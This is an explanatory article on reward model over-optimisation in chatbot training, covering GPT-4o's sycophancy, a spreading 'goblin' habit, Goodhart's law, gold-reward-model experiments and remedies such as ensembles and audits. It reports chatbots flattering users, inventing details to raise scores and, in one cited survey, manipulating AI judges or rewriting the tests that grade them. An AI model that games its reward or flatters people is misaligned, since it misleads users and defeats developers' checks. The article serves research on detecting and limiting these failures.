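In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate each answer during reinforcement learning. These signals cover qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative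 weights shapes the model's final behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The covariance rule shows how this could happen. When developers add up weighted rewards, the covariances add up with the same weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery has a covariance of −0.10 with the primary reward and +0.15 with the thumbs signal. If the weights are 70% and 30%, the total is −0.025, and training reduces flattery. If both weights are 50%, the total is +0.025, and training increases it. Only the weights have changed, and each signal may still be useful for other purposes.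 OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or covariances, so nobody outside the company can check whether this is what happened.

Other developers have found similar problems with rewards based on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta on chatbots that play characters, found that people typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. They often don't press the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, but do press it once they get a full answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers decided not to use such models directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

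In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot partly on a reward that predicted users' "love" reactions. The chatbot began to say "bye!" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users had tended to leave love reactions when ending a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn.

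OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The results of its automated behaviour tests were generally good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because they rely partly on thumbs ratings, they were unlikely to expose a fault that came from training on thumbs ratings.

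Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company trusted the good numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the worst effects, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

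OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Most of these changes are meant to catch a bad model before release. For training, OpenAI promised in its first post to revise how it collects feedback and to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction.

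The episode is good evidence that a large company can release a chatbot with a serious fault that its metrics didn't detect. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

### A reward that spread beyond its purpose

A year later, OpenAI published more direct evidence about a less serious habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and kept spreading in later models. OpenAI traced this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

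OpenAI had used a separate reward to train this personality. To test that reward, the company compared its scores for answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with either word scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This is close to the measurement the covariance rule requires, though OpenAI did not report how large the differences were or whether the scores came from a trained reward model or an AI judge.

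The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where this reward didn't apply. During training, mentions of the creatures rose in those answers by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. The formula for the best policy can't explain this, because it treats every prompt separately. A chatbot uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to mention goblins in one setting can make it mention them in others.

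Later training can strengthen the habit. OpenAI had reused some of the chatbot's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention goblins.

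## What happens when the score is optimised too far

Over-optimisation makes a chatbot's answers worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is more serious than a quirk such as mentioning goblins too often, which leaves the chatbot about as useful as before. Researchers usually treat over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now more often quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure stops working, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which can occur together.

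Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary inaccuracy in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers is probably good, but the reward model probably overrates it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the measure no longer works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example for reward models, in which longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model then keeps giving higher scores to longer answers, even when the extra words no longer help.

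Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. The length shortcut described earlier is an example, because padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart happens when someone with different goals exploits the measure. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people started breeding them. A chatbot would do something similar if it deliberately manipulated the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable of this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that are. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of rent-seeking chatbots looked for text addressed to the grader and found none in 46,500 answers, though those chatbots had at most 2 billion parameters. A survey of reward hacking by a different group, also named Wang and colleagues,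 describes more capable systems that manipulate AI judges or rewrite the tests that grade them.

### Random error slows progress but doesn't reverse it

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error. If quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, then

expected quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

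With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A higher score always means better answers on average, because only half of the increase is due to luck. Gao and colleagues, who prove this formula, point out that it can't explain a fall in quality as the score rises. Such a fall must come from errors of a different kind.

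One possibility is that a few errors are enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives one answer in a million a score of 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats, so the KL penalty does little to prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty instead makes quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

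Even heavy-tailed errors of this kind only cancel the gain, so the answers end up about as good as they were at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

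Heavy tails probably don't explain the observed declines. Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random token strings were also roughly normal in one model, but ambiguous in another. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from its starting point, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They measured only scores, and light-tailed scores don't strictly rule out heavy-tailed errors, but that combination would be an odd coincidence.

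The remaining errors are systematic, meaning they depend on what an answer is like. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer of L hundred words has a quality of 2L − L²/2. Quality peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400, the same as for an empty answer. If the training data contains only answers of 50 to 150 words, longer answers are better within that range, and a reward model could reasonably learn to give one point per hundred words. A policy trained on that score improves until its answers reach 200 words. After that, every extra word raises the score but lowers the quality. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem doesn't cover this case because the error isn't independent of quality, and they acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

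### The experiment with a gold reward model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers have to compare the reward model's score with human judgements at many points during training, which takes a lot of human labels. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a model. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot against each proxy.

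In both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell as optimisation continued. The researchers described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much real improvement the proxy offers, and b measures how quickly that improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart. They think regressional Goodhart affects a, making the gold score initially grow more slowly than the proxy score.

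For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. The table shows an example with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2.5 here. Six samples already give almost two-thirds of the maximum gain. Losing all of it would take 200 billion samples, far more than anyone will draw, because the KL divergence in best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n.

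Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way. Its formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and returns to its starting value at d = 12.2, or 148 nats. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Training would therefore reach this large divergence in only 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

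Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold score. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained with DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and it had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so their data don't show which of Gao and colleagues' two formulas is better.

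Larger proxies did better. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and in reinforcement learning a smaller b could account for the whole effect. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it at all.

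The chatbot's size had little effect on when over-optimisation began. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the DPO experiments, however, the smallest models over-optimised almost immediately. These results are compatible because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a small one has the weaknesses of a small proxy. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the implicit reward of their weaker models tracked answer length much more closely, and crude rules like that fail outside the training data.

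Gao and colleagues' data include an example of over-optimisation in which the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it gave the highest score to a sentence about a tornado as a "swirling cloud of swirling air". The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two answers, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. But single prompts don't follow the formulas closely. The proxy's top answer out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

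### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is smaller than log M, the developers aren't using everything the data can tell them. If K is larger, the extra freedom gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

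Adding comparisons raises the ceiling slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number, M. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so the ceiling rises by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. This hundredfold increase in labelling would also justify only about 5 more nats of KL divergence.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. One half of the proof limits how much a policy can gain at a given KL divergence from a baseline policy that chooses answers independently of their quality, and so gets average ones. If the divergence is K nats, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues'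 curves, where the gold score rises in proportion to d.

The other half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about any others. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number. The best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. In general, the best of N is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which is where log M comes from. (The full result also allows for only a fraction of the answers being relevant to any given prompt.)

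Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The best of those answers falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. Noisy labels reduce the gain for small datasets but don't change the form of the law.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, √(log M) explained between 94.7%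 and 99.2%.

This is strong evidence that the returns diminish quickly but weaker evidence for the square root. Log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two curves have almost the same shape over the range of the experiment, although the square root fitted the larger proxies better when the labels were clean. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit must have come from the greater variety of prompts. The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the 22% illustrates the theory and isn't a forecast for any particular reward model.

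Adding more human labels brings similarly modest gains. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

### Rent

Aouad and colleagues took all their samples from one fixed chatbot, without training a policy. In the rent-seeking study from the previous section, Wang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty. They borrow "rent" from economics, where it means income obtained without creating value, and define an answer's rent as its proxy score minus its gold score, both measured in standard deviations.

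The gold score was the average of the scores from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Wang and colleagues used it to label about 110,000 pairs of answers. They then used those labels to train their proxies, some built on Qwen and some on Llama. The Qwen proxies were better for the same amount of data, so the researchers trained one on 3,000 pairs to match the accuracy of a Llama proxy trained on 20,000. Both chose the better answer 79.8% of the time. If their accuracy had differed, that might have explained any difference between the resulting chatbots.

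They then trained a Qwen chatbot and a Llama chatbot against each proxy for 600 steps, three times for each combination. To summarise the results, they calculated a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the rise in the proxy score is not matched by a rise in the gold score. An index above 1 means that true quality fell. The table gives the index as a percentage, along with the share of ordinary factual questions that each chatbot answered correctly.

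| Chatbot | Trained on | Rent, as share of proxy gain | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Neither proxy | – | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 41% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 43% | 21% |
| Llama | Neither proxy | – | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 61% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 66% | 2% |

Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was rent, and most of that rent came late in training. In one run with the Qwen chatbot and the Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 after 50 steps to 0.39 after 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so nearly all the later improvement in the proxy score was rent. The earlier gains were real, and AI judges from an unrelated model family gave the final chatbots from this combination a win rate of about 67% against the original.

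Wang and colleagues think the Llama chatbots had more rent because they started out weaker, which left them with less real quality to gain.

As described in the previous section, chatbots trained on the Qwen proxy almost always invented details about things that don't exist, and those trained on the Llama proxy left most factual questions unanswered. In the original chatbots' answers, invented details scored 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty on the Qwen proxy, but 0.80 to 1.12 below it on the gold score.

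Formatting and length also produced rent. The researchers stripped headings, lists and bold type from the answers and scored them again. This removed 35% of the rent that the Qwen chatbot had gained from the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% of the rent under the Llama proxy. Length was associated with 14–30% of the rent, depending on the combination of chatbot and proxy. Together, formatting, length and the other surface features that the researchers could count explained up to half of the rent.

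The average gold score never collapsed, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. But the Llama chatbot trained on the Llama proxy went from answering 35% of factual questions correctly to 2%. The prompts used for the gold average came from a general collection that rarely includes questions without an answer, and the researchers saw the damage only when they tested for it separately.

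### Plateau or decline

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, while Wang and colleagues saw it level off. An obvious difference is the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. When they used a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 with stronger penalties (β = 0.01 and 0.05). This evidence is thin, because each figure comes from a single run and the loss of 0.067 is within the range of 0 to 0.10 that they found at their usual setting of 0.005.

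Gao and colleagues also tried various KL penalties in one set of runs. At a given KL divergence, a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but not a higher gold score. It also made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can keep the gold score from declining by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it doesn't raise the gold score the policy reaches at a given distance.

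If optimisation stops near the peak, the score will appear to have plateaued, because the top of the curve is flat. In the best-of-n example, the gold score stays within 4% of its maximum from 150 samples to 22,000. In the reinforcement learning example, it stays within about 7% between 9 and 36 nats. So at least some reported plateaus could have turned into declines if optimisation had continued.

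KL figures don't settle how far along the curve each study went. Wang and colleagues' chatbots ended up between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points, which would be far past the peak in the example above. But Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality, while small, well-aimed changes can have large effects. They found that reinforcement learning increases KL divergence far more than best-of-n sampling does. The two methods' gold scores were much closer when compared at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher.

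The quality of the proxy matters too. Some of Gao and colleagues' proxies had only a few million parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues' had at least a billion. The amount of training data also makes a large difference. When selecting the best of 64 samples, Wang and colleagues' average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, an ideal proxy would never cause a decline. Its score for each answer would be the expected quality given the data, so proxy and gold scores would agree on average, and further optimisation would just stop helping. On this view, gold scores plateau when the data has no more information to offer, and decline only if the proxy is also wrong about answers unlike those in its data.

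The survey by the other Wang and colleagues describes decline as guaranteed when developers optimise a flawed score hard enough. It cites work showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n sampling. This is a sensible warning, but it is too strong as a description of ordinary training runs. Independent, light-tailed error causes no decline, and the 2026 runs levelled off despite a lot of rent. Whether a developer reaches a decline, and how soon, depends on the proxy and on when training stops.

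### A gold reward model is not a person

Most of these numbers come from experiments that treat a gold reward model's score as the truth, so errors in that model could make the problem look smaller or larger than it is. If the gold model shares a blind spot with the proxy, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score, and the experiment understates the problem. Shared blind spots are a concern because Gao and colleagues built their gold and proxy models on the same architecture, and Wang and colleagues built both kinds on Qwen and Llama. But the gold model also learned from ordinary answers and may score strange ones inaccurately, so some of a measured decline could be its own error. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge.

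Wang and colleagues checked their gold score against AI judges from two other companies. The judges agreed with it on 85–87% of the pairs they decided, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. The plateau is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of the gold models, but it could still reflect a bias that all these systems share, such as one toward fluent, confident prose.

An older experiment with human labellers best answers the objection. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one of their early reward models, using a range of KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that the labellers liked better than before. With more optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and the gap grew until the predictions were anti-correlated with the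 labellers' preferences. The same thing happened when the researchers optimised ROUGE, the word-overlap formula, except that quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

Human judges also see quality rise and then fall, at least for summaries optimised against a 2020 reward model. No one in these studies has shown that the coefficients carry over from a gold model to human judges. A developer could use the formulas to expect a peak, and a later one with a larger proxy and more data, but it would be a mistake to treat a figure such as 1,400 samples as a safe limit for a real product.

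Gao and colleagues note that their experiment covers only the gap between the reward model and the human labels, not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. As an example of the second gap, they mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o may be another example. In such cases the labellers' approval can keep rising with the score, so a test that relies on their approval won't show any over-optimisation.

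## Ways to limit over-optimisation

### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to stop training when quality is near its peak. To find the peak, developers need to check quality at many points during training, using human judgements or some other measure better than the reward model's score.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point throughout training, but somebody still has to choose the penalty's weight, β. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping early (see the previous section). PPO also discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the KL penalty, though Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why.

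In the rent study, Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a decline. The two findings suggest that a penalty is useful insurance for a developer who doesn't know where the peak is, but is unlikely to raise it.

A KL penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also make the policy worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. They needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation of a single reward model, which also made the final policy significantly worse. The penalty discourages every change from the starting policy, good or bad. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) argues that it can therefore exclude policies whose answers are well covered by the preference data, and that it still leaves room for reward hacking.

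Training may also restrain the model more than the nominal β suggests. In the forecasting study, changing β had less effect than theory predicts. Wang and colleagues found that the results fit a hidden penalty of about 0.0065 from the training process itself. With that added, raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 multiplies the total penalty by only 1.8, close to the observed effect of 1.9. A later test gave a hidden penalty of 0.0029 when the reward for formatting rose and none when it fell, so developers shouldn't rely on it.

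### Combining several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score very differently. The table shows invented scores from five reward models for two answers to the career prompt.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and useful | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |
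| Cites made-up statistics | 3.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.8 | 1.07 |

The mean favours the made-up statistics because one model badly overrates them. The other two rules favour the plain answer.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with groups of five reward models. The models in each group shared a base model and training data, and differed only in the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. To imitate human disagreement, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, combining small reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average for a single one. Using the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but a small one (β = 0.01) was enough and caused no notable loss of quality.

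Combining reward models only works if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from a mistake they all share. Averaging five models cuts the remaining 0.4 to 0.08, so the total falls to 0.68. Averaging a thousand would still leave the shared 0.6. Taking the lowest score doesn't help if all five overrate the same answer.

Reward models with the same pretraining are likely to share mistakes because they start from the same internal features. If the base model represents a tidy list and a thorough answer similarly, training on a modest number of comparisons, in any order, may not separate the two.

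Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They built five reward models from each language model. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks lower than those from the same run did, because reward models from the same run overrated the same answers.

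(Because comparisons don't fix a score's zero point, the lower of two models' scores can be meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.)

Averaging the scores of several reward models can limit over-optimisation, and it helps more when the models come from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling of summaries, a single reward model of the largest size picked answers that beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a bigger reward model. The average of five models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and the average of five from different runs reached 90%. But even the most varied groups missed serious flaws. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against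 the combined score. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that groups of reward models reveal uncertainty well when the choice between answers is close, but badly when answers are far from the training data, because every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward those distant answers.

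Scoring every answer with five models also takes about five times the computation. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single network. One version, WARM, uses models with the same starting point, so it has the same problem with shared errors. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust designs on a bias that all three rewarded. Biased answers became more common with every design, and fastest with WARM.

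A newer comparison is less favourable to ensembles than Coste and colleagues' results. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters and recorded each method's highest gold score during training. Plain PPO reached 1.20, compared with 0.94 for averaging several reward models and 1.00 for penalising their disagreement. These peak scores assume that training stops at the best moment, whereas Coste and colleagues measured quality at the end of training. The two results could both be right if ensembles mainly protect developers who train for too long.

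The method proposed in the same paper reached 1.43. It assumes the true scores could differ from the reward model's by up to a set total, and minimises the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy's true score could fall below that of the best policy. Suppose two answers score 3.0 and 2.5 and the possible error totals 2. Ordinary training without a KL penalty would end up always giving the first answer. Maximising the worst-case score would give each answer half the time, which ignores the reward model's ranking. Minimising the worst-case regret would give the first answer 62.5% of the time. The compromise is appealing, but the evidence comes from one small chatbot, and the researchers used the gold reward model to tune their settings.

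### Correcting known biases

If developers know that a reward model favours long answers, they can try to remove that bias directly. A method called ODIN trains the reward model with two scoring layers. According to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), one layer learns the preference for length, and the developers then discard it and use only the other layer's score.

Such corrections can go too far, as when the newer reward models penalised padded but correct maths solutions. Correcting one bias also leaves others in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) states that methods aimed at one bias typically generalise poorly beyond narrow settings.

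Biases can also overlap, so testing them one at a time can understate their effect. In the forecasting study, deleting headers and bold type from an answer lowered its score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. Either kind of formatting apparently earned most of the bonus by itself. A developer who tested list markers alone would conclude that they hardly mattered, and removing the reward for only one kind of formatting might achieve little.

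More general methods don't require developers to name the bias. InfoRM, one of the designs tested in *Alignment Tampering*, is meant to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model during training. Duan and colleagues build the score from a small number of non-negative factors and model how uncertain those factors are. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. But neither method has an independent way to identify what is irrelevant. If length predicts the labels well, either method could easily keep it. In the tests above, InfoRM still gave biased answers higher scores, and its peak gold score in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's comparison was only 0.87.

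### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's current answers, as Anthropic did for its early assistant.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of retraining. Their chatbot had 410 million parameters, and they mostly used reward models with 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score after the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

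The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But fresh answers also help, since reward models trained only on the latest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, still did much better than the first one.

Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds was no better overall than using the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked better, and nearly as well as pooling all the data.

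The policy's starting point in each round affects over-optimisation. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was safest, but it discarded what the policy had learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, early damage persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies did better but couldn't recover runs that had over-optimised badly, so a better reward model evidently can't always repair a policy that has already exploited a worse one.

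Collecting new human labels and retraining a large reward model are both expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this expense by feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updating only a small part of the reward model after each training step. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat test, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The method needs no new labels because it treats the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected ones. It therefore probably cannot correct a reward model that confidently ranks a bad answer first.

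### Spot checks by a stronger scorer

If a better scorer exists but is too expensive to use on every answer, developers can use it on some of them. In the rent study, Wang and colleagues called these checks audits and tested them on the Qwen chatbot trained against the Qwen proxy. An answer that escaped the audit received its proxy score as usual. An audited answer received

reward = gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

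where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was high enough that 90% of the original chatbots' answers would have escaped a fine.

Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.5, so its rent is 1.5. If the tolerance is 1.1, the rent exceeds it by 0.4. If developers audit 20% of answers with F = 5, the fine for this answer is 2 when it is audited. If they audit 2% with F = 50, the fine is 20. The average fine is 0.4 in both cases. Economists have long debated whether such schemes deter people equally well, and the experiment tested whether they deter chatbots equally well.

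The table shows the results after 600 steps. The win rate is against the chatbot before reinforcement learning, according to two AI judges.

| Training | Answers audited | Win rate | Rent, as share of proxy gain | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 41% | 424 |
| Random audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 20% | 479 |
| Random audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 21% | 416 |
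| Random audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 11% | 504 |
| Random audits, no fines | 5% | 68.0% | 37% | 423 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8% | 73.1% | 5% | 470 |
| Gold score only | 100% | 75.7% | −26% | 525 |
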